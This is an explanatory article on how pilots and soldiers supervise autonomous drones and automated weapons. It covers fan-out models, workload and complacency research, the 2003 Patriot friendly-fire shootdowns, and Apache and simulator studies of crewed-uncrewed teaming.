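# Pilots and soldiers as managers of autonomous aircraft and drones

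## From flying one aircraft to managing several

Crewed-uncrewed teaming is the military practice of putting uncrewed machines on the same mission as people, who may be in an aircraft, in a vehicle or on foot. In the past, a drone often needed several people to run it. Armed forces are now testing systems in which one pilot or soldier gives tasks to several aircraft or drones and software flies them. This person is called a mission manager, though air forces also use battle manager, mission commander or quarterback. Supporters expect the change to turn the human from an operator into a commander, while critics expect the human to be busy but mostly watching and approving.

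### One pilot and two drones

In a simple example of the role, a fighter pilot orders two drones to patrol a stretch of airspace and then continues flying the fighter.

US Air Force pilots have already done something close to this. In 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones during air combat training in Florida, according to *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025). Hodges, who writes for the Air Force's own research laboratory, says the flight reduced pilot workload but gives no measurement. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The YFQ-44A is a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's name for a jet-powered, semi-autonomous drone that flies with crewed fighters.

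In the patrol mission the work divides roughly like this:

- The pilot chooses the area, sets the limits and changes the task when the situation changes. The orders go through the pilot-vehicle interface, meaning the displays and controls that connect the cockpit to the drones. The pilot also keeps the decision to use a weapon.
- The software does the continuous work. One layer keeps each drone in the air. A separate layer, mission autonomy, turns "patrol here" into headings, speeds, altitudes and sensor use.
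- Some matters still belong clearly to neither. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists the limits of the drone's tactical autonomy, the authorisation of weapons, and what a drone does under jamming or after it loses contact.

According to Chip.pl's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026), a drone that lost contact could probably still fly safely and carry out part of its earlier instructions, but without new target data or orders. The outlet also notes that the Air Force did not disclose how often the pilot intervened in the October test, how long the delays were, or how much the pilot's load grows with each extra drone. Those figures would show whether the patrol mission is easy or hard.

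### Supervisory control, in the loop and on the loop

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this division of work supervisory control long before anyone tried it with fighters. In his strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, people program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means repeatedly measuring the error and correcting it, as an autopilot does with altitude.

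The pilot gives the patrol order in seconds and may not give another for minutes, but information from the drones keeps arriving for as long as they fly.

Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは*, a Japanese primer on supervisory control, describes Sheridan's model, which has two computers. The one near the human translates the human's instructions and presents the machine's state in a form a person can understand. The one near the machine controls it. In the patrol mission, the pilot-vehicle interface is the computer near the human, and the mission autonomy on board each drone is the computer near the machine. A pilot can therefore go wrong either by trusting a drone that flies badly or by trusting a display that presents the drone's state badly.

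Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, break supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Picking the patrol area is planning, and sending the order is programming. If one drone then turns away from its area, the pilot has to notice the turn (monitoring), work out whether a fault or an enemy radar caused it (diagnosing), and send the drone back or leave it alone (intervening). These three steps account for most of the difficulty, and they can come at any point in the mission.

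Designers decide separately how much the drones may do without the pilot. A human is in the loop when the machine waits for a human decision, and on the loop when the machine acts unless a human stops it. Suppose a drone on patrol detects a hostile radar. With the pilot in the loop, it keeps circling until the pilot approves an attack. With the pilot on the loop, it announces the attack and carries it out unless the pilot objects in time.

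Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), simulated an on-the-loop design. Their software armed and fired weapons by itself once the simulation's rules of engagement allowed it, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. If the operator is busy and misses that window, the shot goes ahead, whereas in an in-the-loop design, inattention delays the shot and the target may escape. The operator's ability to intervene is therefore a weak assurance unless someone also knows what else the operator was doing during the 30 seconds.

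### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that tasks take up. Researchers measure it in three ways, most commonly with NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a task, the pilot rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is inexpensive and its scores are easy to compare across studies, but it measures how loaded the pilot felt, and a single score for a whole patrol can hide one very bad minute among twenty quiet ones.

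Another measure is performance on a side task. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, suggest giving the operator mental arithmetic or a sorting task and measuring how much gets done. If the operator does more of the side task without doing the main job worse, the machine is taking less attention than before. Fighter pilots already have a side task, since they must watch their own radar picture. Body sensors, such as heart-rate monitors and eye trackers, are the remaining source of evidence.

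Cummings and Mitchell use the standard three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. On the patrol, a pilot may see that the second drone has left its track, understand that it is avoiding a radar, and foresee that the gap will let an enemy aircraft through in three minutes. High workload can reduce awareness because tasks compete for attention. Reducing the workload does not always help, because low workload can also reduce awareness through boredom and automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right.

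Trust calibration means matching how much a person relies on a machine to how reliable the machine is. A pilot who trusts the drones too little checks them every few seconds, which takes about as much attention as flying them. Too much trust can lead the pilot to look away while a failing navigation unit carries a drone out of its area. Calibration is hard here because a patrol gives the pilot few chances to learn how reliable the drones are, and good performance in calm air is little evidence of how a drone will perform under jamming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 survey of the field by Chen, Yoon and colleagues, still lists trust calibration among the open challenges.

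### How many machines one person can direct

Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one person can direct at once. Olsen and Goodrich compute it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the human needs to bring it back. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the effort is thinking, which a stopwatch cannot see.)

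Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose that each drone can patrol for 120 seconds before it needs the pilot, who then takes 20 seconds to deal with it. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. While one drone patrols, the pilot has time to deal with six others at 20 seconds each, and returns to the first just as its 120 seconds run out. The pilot can therefore manage seven drones, and the formula gives the same result: (120 + 20) / 20 = 7.

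Olsen and Goodrich also invert the ratio to get the share of a person's time that one machine takes. In this example the share is 20 / 140, or about 14 per cent, so two drones take about 29 per cent and seven take all of it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. A 70 per cent ceiling would allow four drones here.

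Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time, here 20 seconds, into choosing which machine to help, recovering its context, planning what it should do and expressing that plan as a command. Entering the command is rarely the largest part. They suspect that recovering context, which means working out where the machine is and what it was doing, limits fan-out the most, and they expect it to take longer as machines are added. Interaction time is therefore not constant, and the formula overestimates fan-out for large teams.

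Cummings and Mitchell attacked another assumption, that the human attends to a machine the moment it needs help. Real machines wait. Sometimes the operator is busy with a different machine, and sometimes the operator has not noticed the problem at all. They added this waiting time to the denominator:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this formula is equivalent to the old one. With 20 seconds of waiting, the patrol example gives 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4, and with 100 seconds it gives 2.

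Their experiment suggests that waiting has a large effect. Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers and most with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each had one of four levels of software help, from a plain table of times to the automatic firing with a 30-second veto. Interactions averaged about 82 seconds, and waits in a queue averaged 35. When an operator failed to notice that an aircraft needed help, the delay averaged about 264 seconds. Delays of this kind made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the times in seconds.

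When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, where operators had least to do. One version highlighted future busy periods and recommended fixes, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. The comparison between versions is weak evidence because only three people used each one, and the two researchers acknowledge that their numbers were small. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues did is stronger, since it held across the versions.

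Fan-out also depends on how much the pilot trusts the drones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can actually operate alone and how long the human thinks it can. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. Its own model predicts that actual fan-out falls further below its maximum as the gap between the two times grows. In the patrol example, misjudging the time in either direction reduces the number of drones a pilot can manage. A pilot who believes that a 120-second drone can operate alone for only 60 seconds returns to it twice as often, and the original formula gives (60 + 20) / 20 = 4. A pilot who believes that it can operate alone for 240 seconds leaves it in trouble for two minutes, and the formula with waiting time gives 120 / (20 + 120) + 1, which is less than two.

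### What the formulas leave out

Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a prediction. Even that limit is too high for a fighter pilot, because the people in these models do not have an aircraft of their own to fly. In *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*, an article on drone wingmen, Roza quotes the historian Peter Aleshire, who says the hardest thing about flying an F-16 is "handling the bewildering onslaught of information". If flying and fighting leave a third of the pilot's time for drones, the seven in the example become two. Even that assumes the pilot is free when the drones need attention, which is not guaranteed in combat.

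The formulas also leave out the enemy. They use average times, as if machines needed help at a steady rate. At a 2022 trade show, Roza tried a mock cockpit in which the manufacturer Collins Aerospace let visitors direct six simulated drones. One lost its jamming sensor, another could not release its bombs, two were shot down, and a cyberattack disabled the weapons on Roza's own aircraft. The failures were invented for a sales demonstration, but problems in combat do tend to come together, and when the pilot is also in danger. An average of 20 seconds per drone is therefore a poor guide to how a pilot would cope when four drones need help in the same minute.

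However, the formulas may underestimate how many machines one person can manage, because they assume each machine works independently and needs its own instructions. Software can also coordinate drones with each other. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind software has flown several CCAs in one formation. If a pilot can give one order to a group, the pilot's workload depends less on the number of aircraft than on the number of separate problems they produce.

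The most serious gap in these models is that they don't measure the quality of the pilot's decisions. They count an interaction as finished when the machine is performing acceptably again. If the drones request approval of a target and the pilot gives it in two seconds without looking, interaction time drops from 20 seconds to two and fan-out rises from seven to 61, even though the pilot has stopped thinking. Any claim that one person can handle a certain number of drones therefore needs a second figure showing how good the decisions were at that number.

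Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said in December 2026 that operators in general already face "a massive cognitive load" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wants pilots' decisions with drones to become largely intuitive. That would save time, but an interface that makes a lethal decision feel obvious could also make it harder to question.

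Every such arrangement raises the questions of what judgment the new role demands and whether the workload leaves room to exercise it. On the patrol, the pilot has to decide where the drones go and what they may do on their own, recognise when a drone's behaviour no longer serves the purpose of the order, and answer for any use of force. A pilot may have full authority but no time to use it, and a supervisor with hours of quiet can still miss the one moment that calls for a decision. Another concern over a career is moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make good moral judgments because they lack practice.

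## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and how supervisors become passive monitors

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van and missile launchers. Computers track objects in the sky, classify them and run most of an engagement, while two soldiers in the van supervise. Their job was an early version of the one air forces now plan for pilots who will supervise drones, and investigators examined the crews' work in unusual detail.

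Patriot has two engagement modes: semi-automatic, with the operator in the loop, and automatic, with the operator on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, argues that a high tolerance for mistakes made sense in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where a radar track is much easier to misread, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step.

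### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The crew's screen displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and it showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. It then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

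The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a series of faults behind that icon. The Patriot software used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, written to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought that criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and gave its crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through another battery's radio. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters.)

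The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, gives less than a minute and adds that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The one-minute figure is better supported because the British investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, though Hawley may be counting only the last stage of the decision.

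In that minute the crew did query the aircraft, but it didn't reply, which was consistent with the icon. Headquarters might have told the crew that friendly aircraft were returning along that route, but the link was poor. The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting would have been dangerous if the icon had been right, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

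### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to switch the launchers to standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

In April, according to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused the first available one to fire. The interceptor had its own seeker, which switches on near the target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what it had hit.

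The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If they were all looking at radar data corrupted by the same interference, their agreement was closer to a single check than to three independent ones.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because the evidence available after the launch was enough to justify aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Someone who thinks no battery has been ordered to fire has no reason to look for a missile to abort. The safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado shootdown depended on everyone remembering how two settings interacted.

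### Trusting a system that is nearly always right

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

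Trust in the system was both reasonable and dangerous. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of roughly 0.005 per cent per flight. But the crews fired on only 11 occasions, so 18 per cent of their engagements were wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the same two errors had occurred, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The board says that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Crews learn how often the system is right overall, but when an alarm appears they need to know how often alarms are right, which depends on how many real enemies are flying.

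The crew that shot down the Tornado watched its screen and followed its rules, but it was passive in accepting the computer's classification and looking for little that might contradict it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, worried more generally about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory for help. He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor might stop checking in either state, having too little to do during the boredom and too much during the panic.

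### Too much to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

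The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. The steady group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so too much trust in good machines doesn't fully explain the result. A plausible explanation is that a change in reliability gives people a reason to keep checking, while a machine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes stops attracting attention.

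When the researchers took away the steering and fuel tasks and left monitoring as the only job, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore had more to do with how people divided limited attention than with a fixed attitude towards the machine. Someone with three jobs puts less effort into the one that a machine is already doing, which is often sensible but causes problems when the machine fails. Thirty minutes on a personal computer is very different from war, and no participant's mistake could kill anyone, but the experiment isolates the effect of extra tasks in a way that an accident inquiry cannot.

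### Too little to do

The monitoring-only result comes from half-hour sessions, and real shifts last much longer, so it does not establish that a supervisor with no other work will be reliable.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had participants supervise several simulated uncrewed vehicles for a four-hour shift. The vehicles' scheduling software sometimes made imperfect plans. All three workloads tested were low, with the system requiring the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or about 24, 12 or 8 times per shift.

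Over the four hours, the participants became less able to keep their attention on the task, but they generally responded faster to events that the system generated. A supervisor can get quicker at answering prompts while attending less to what happens between them. This is a serious problem when an important event comes without a prompt, or when the prompt is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a clear prompt and responded to it in time, but it needed wider knowledge of the airspace, which a crew can only build up in the quiet period before an alarm.

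In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis that Cummings supervised, Hart studied operators on a long search, track and destroy mission with an automated planner. Operators with low vigilance did worse than those with high vigilance, but those who managed their distraction well could still perform well. An operator who looks away and checks back at sensible intervals may lose little. This works best when trouble develops slowly, and an air defence crew with a minute to decide cannot rely on it.

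### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of inattention can end in the same missed failure, but the remedies conflict, since lightening the load makes a bored supervisor worse. To find out which problem a crew has, an observer could plant faults that trigger no alarm and record four things:

- When the misses happen. An overloaded person misses faults in the busiest minutes, whereas a bored person misses more as the hours pass, including when nothing else is going on.
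- Where the eyes go. An eye tracker would show an overloaded operator looking at other displays that matter, and a bored operator looking at nothing relevant.
- How loaded the operator is, with repeated measurements throughout the shift to catch a final minute of panic.
- What happens when the observer removes a task. If detection recovers, as it did in the 1993 experiment, overload was the cause.

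Reaction time to alarms would be a poor test, given the results of the four-hour study. Nobody had measurements of this kind from the Patriot vans in 2003, and the Defense Science Board notes that the data were often not enough to establish exact causes. Both explanations fit a crew that was waiting for ballistic missiles in the middle of the night, with up to 50 tracks on its screen and a minute to act.

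### Why supervisors may need more training

Hawley argues that more automation calls for more skill in the operator, though developers of automated systems often assume it calls for less. Software takes over the routine cases and leaves people the ones it handles badly. To recognise such a case, an operator has to understand how the software classifies a track and what might cause it to make a mistake. Operators no longer learn this from daily practice, because the software now does the daily work, so training has to teach it and has to include confusing and surprising cases. Otherwise, Hawley says, a crew adds nothing, and the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official designation.

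By his account, the Army moved in the other direction after 1991, cutting training for operators and crews and putting less experienced people on the consoles. The Army's own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". In a 2003 briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other aircraft had atrophied.

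Hawley first made his argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, so it does not rest on hindsight alone. By his own account, a senior technical specialist on the investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board separately reached a similar view and called for more operator control and for changes to software, displays and training. Nobody has shown how much better a well-trained crew would have done in the same van with the same display icons.

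The Army did make changes, and they had mixed results:

- After the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. Because a ballistic missile can leave too little time to ask permission, Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.
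- The Army added more oversight of firing decisions. In 2006 it tested new software along with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post modelled on those of Navy cruisers, which would move the decision away from two people in a van.
- Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews to question the system's classifications. They did not make the courses much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

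The 2006 test came closest to a trial of the reforms, and it went badly. According to Hawley's 2007 report, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. The test therefore shows that new software and a new command post did not solve the problem by themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether better training would have.

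A competing view is that training comes too late to matter much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, treats brittleness, the tendency of software to fail in unusual situations, as a design problem and not an operator problem. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is fielded, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Hawley partly agrees. He complains that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement, and by 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be. He writes that people are very poor at it and that expecting them to do it reliably may be unreasonable. But he does not want to abolish automatic modes, because a crew that insisted on checking every shot in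 a mass missile attack would be overwhelmed. Effective supervision depends on both design and training, because operators need controls they can adjust and must know when to use them.

### From the Patriot van to the cockpit

Patriot crews are only partly comparable to pilots directing drones from a cockpit. A Patriot crew waits for threats to come to it, while a pilot sends drones out with a task and limits, and so makes some of the decisions before any danger arises. A drone that detects something doubtful can often keep circling, but a Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar cannot wait long. Designers of drone software may also be able to offer finer settings than Patriot's single switch, such as limits on area, target type or time.

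In other ways the pilot is worse off. The Patriot crew had no vehicle to steer, whereas the fighter pilot has to fly, watch a radar and survive, which is close to the mix of tasks that produced complacency in 1993. A pilot in a single-seat fighter also has no crewmate. Boredom is a smaller risk in combat, though a long patrol could cause it just before a sudden fight.

Evidence from commercial delivery drones is more recent and more encouraging. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied pilots who supervise drones for the company Wing. Oregon State University and Wing ran the study together on Wing's simulator. Each pilot worked two 60-minute sessions, one with 25 to 30 drones expected in the air at a time and one with 80 to 100. During each session a crewed aircraft came near the drones, later two came at once, and finally the weather turned bad. The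 researchers used sensors, including a chest strap, an eye tracker and armbands, to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted 60 or more as overload and less than 20 as underload.

The larger number of drones did not significantly change overall workload, which generally stayed in the normal range, and pilots had good to very good situation awareness in every condition. They looked mostly at the display of nearby crewed aircraft and much less at the drones themselves. The researchers conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

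That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The data for the busiest condition cover only six pilots, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. Every pilot did the high-number session second, after an hour of practice with the low number. The researchers also interrupted the pilots with questions about their workload or the situation 30 times an hour, whereas the system in the four-hour boredom study required input from the operator at most six times an hour. Wing's pilots had little chance to drift off, and an hour is too short to show whether they would have. They also knew roughly when to expect the new weather report.

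The study lends some support to the idea that workload depends less on the number of drones than on the problems they produce, at least when each drone handles most of its own problems and the pilot mainly intervenes by pausing the whole operation. Adams and colleagues had expected the number of drones to matter little, and planned a second phase to look for the factors that make supervision harder. Their pilots faced no enemy, used no weapons and had no aircraft of their own to fly. Studies of US Army aviators in 2026 come closer to combat on the last point, since a helicopter crew has to fly while it directs drones.

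## Helicopter pilots directing drones

US Army Apache crews have worked with drones since 2007, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*, making this the oldest fielded form of crewed-uncrewed teaming. In an Apache attack helicopter, a pilot flies and a copilot-gunner runs the sensors and weapons. The drones have mainly been the Shadow, a small reconnaissance aircraft, and the Gray Eagle, a larger one that can carry missiles. A drone operator on the ground often flies the drone.

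### Five levels of interoperability

A level of interoperability describes how much of a drone's operation a helicopter crew can take over. European Security & Defence's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2019) lists five:

- Level 1: the crew receives the drone's information second-hand, through the drone's ground station.
- Level 2: the crew receives it directly from the drone.
- Level 3: the crew controls the payload, which usually means pointing the camera.
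- Level 4: the crew also controls the drone's flight, except for take-off and landing.
- Level 5: the crew controls everything, including take-off and landing.

Army Aviation, a magazine for Army aviators, counts only the first four levels. European Security & Defence adds a "Level X", which it describes as still evolving, for one crew controlling several drones.

The scale measures how much control the crew holds, not how much the drone can do by itself. At level 2, the operator on the ground flies the drone and points its camera, while the gunner watches the video and can ask for another view. At level 4, the gunner flies the drone and points the camera. Each step up the scale moves work into the cockpit unless software takes it over. A mission manager needs roughly the authority of level 4, plus mission autonomy to do the ground operator's work.

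Older Apaches could only receive video from drones. The version now called the AH-64E has a two-way datalink above its rotor that allows levels 3 and 4, and its crew can use the link to send a drone to a point of interest during flight (AIN, *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft*, 2012). The link works at more than 50 kilometres, according to Van Riper's *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (2014). Van Riper, an Army officer, expected crews to find targets sooner and spend less time exposed to enemy fire.

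In Afghanistan, crews mostly used the lower levels. Lieutenant Colonel Pat Davis, who led an aviation battalion there, told Breaking Defense that drones helped his AH-64E Apache crews in about 60 per cent of the missions in which they fired directly at a target. His crews took over a drone's camera less often, and they flew the drone themselves only in training. Davis was speaking after an event held by Boeing, which makes the Apache, so his praise for the system needs some caution. That caution applies less to his account of how rarely crews used its most advanced feature, since this does little to promote the system.

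### What the gunner sees and drops

The Army studied the gunner's job before it fielded the new datalink. In 2007, ten Apache pilots flew simulated escort missions over Afghan terrain with a drone available at levels 2 to 4. Durbin and Hicks (2009) report the results in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*. Pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning less spare capacity for other tasks. The Army wanted the new Apache to score 5 or lower and would not accept a score above 6.

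The crews thought they had plenty of capacity. Gunners gave an average rating of 2.6 and pilots 2.9. Gunners estimated 3.0 for comparable missions without a drone, so they found the job slightly easier with the extra sensor. They said the drone looked down on targets at a steep angle and from farther away, which made targets easier to find and left more time to deal with them.

Two experienced Apache pilots who watched every mission on monitors and listened to the radio disagreed. They rated the gunners' workload 4.9 and the pilots' 4.3. Both ratings meet the Army's requirement, but a gunner at 4.9 can no longer give other tasks the attention they deserve. The researchers also recorded gunners failing to answer radio calls and letting the helicopter's own targeting sight drift until it reached its limit. Some gunners asked for level 4 control of the drone but never took it because they were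 busy.

Durbin and Hicks suggest that the observers gave higher ratings because they had more information and noticed mistakes that the crews missed. This seems likely, and it points to a weakness of workload questionnaires. A gunner who forgets the targeting sight does not feel the effort of managing it, so the mission can seem easier. The observers' ratings are the better guide to how much capacity the crews had left for judgment, although they are also opinions. The crews had two days of training, which may have left them clumsier than a practised unit.

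An eye tracker recorded where the gunners looked. They spent 49 per cent of the time on the drone's video, 19 per cent on the map display, 14 per cent on the helicopter's own targeting display and 6 per cent looking out of the window. The drone does not seem to be the reason they looked outside so little, because in the one mission flown without a drone, the gunner looked outside only 2 per cent of the time and spent 78 per cent on the targeting display. The drone changed which screen the gunner watched most, but one mission is too few to show whether it changed much else.

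The gunner could look inside the cockpit because the pilot was looking outside about 75 per cent of the time, by the researchers' estimate. Even so, eight in ten pilots said missions with a drone needed more coordination between the two crew members. The Apache is therefore an easier test of the idea than a single-seat fighter, whose pilot has no one else aboard to notice an unanswered radio call.

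According to JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory warned in 2015 that drone video might improve a helicopter crew's awareness of the target at the expense of awareness of their own flying. The laboratory also warned that crews could become disoriented, because the helicopter may be turning one way while the picture on the screen moves another.

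### What remains of the practice

In an Army test in Utah in October 2020, an Apache helicopter and two drones, a Shadow and a Gray Eagle, worked together on a live missile shot. It was the first time the Army had done this with all three, according to the U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG*. The Army has since given up the Shadow, and Apache pilots at Fort Carson in Colorado have turned to Gray Eagles to fill the gap. But Apaches far outnumber Gray Eagles, so for now helicopter crews are more likely to find targets for each other, one pilot told AviationPros.

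He gave an example from a live-fire exercise in South Korea. His helicopter hovered behind a hilltop while another Apache, four kilometres from the target, sent him video of it. He hit the target without seeing it himself. If a drone replaced the second Apache, the decision to fire would be much the same, because the pilot would still have to judge from someone else's picture whether the object on the screen is what it appears to be. But another Apache has a trained crew who can describe what they see and express doubt.

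The same pilot said that working with drones was still new for many of the pilots joining his unit, although the practice was well over a decade old. Crews who rarely have a drone to practise with will find it hard to judge how far to trust it.

### Keeping track of seven drones

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich have been studying a harder version of the job, in which one person flies the helicopter and directs several drones. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) describes their experiment in a simulator of a single-seat attack helicopter, which had a domed screen and six cameras to track the pilot's eyes. The participants were five professional military helicopter pilots who averaged 2,265 flight hours.

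Each pilot read short instructions on a side screen, such as "White Attack V9", and assigned the task to the drone called White by touching a map. The sequence of 44 tasks began with one drone and gradually increased to seven. At eight points the pilot received an instruction to look at a particular drone, and the researchers measured the time between the pilot's eyes leaving the side screen and finding the drone on the map. This time should be longer when the pilot has lost track of the drone and has to search for it.

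| Drones | Responses | Median time (seconds) | Typical distance from the median (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots lose some awareness of where their drones are once they have more than two, and that their capacity is well below the five to seven objects the researchers had expected. They also interpret the wider spread at six and seven drones as a sign of further decline.

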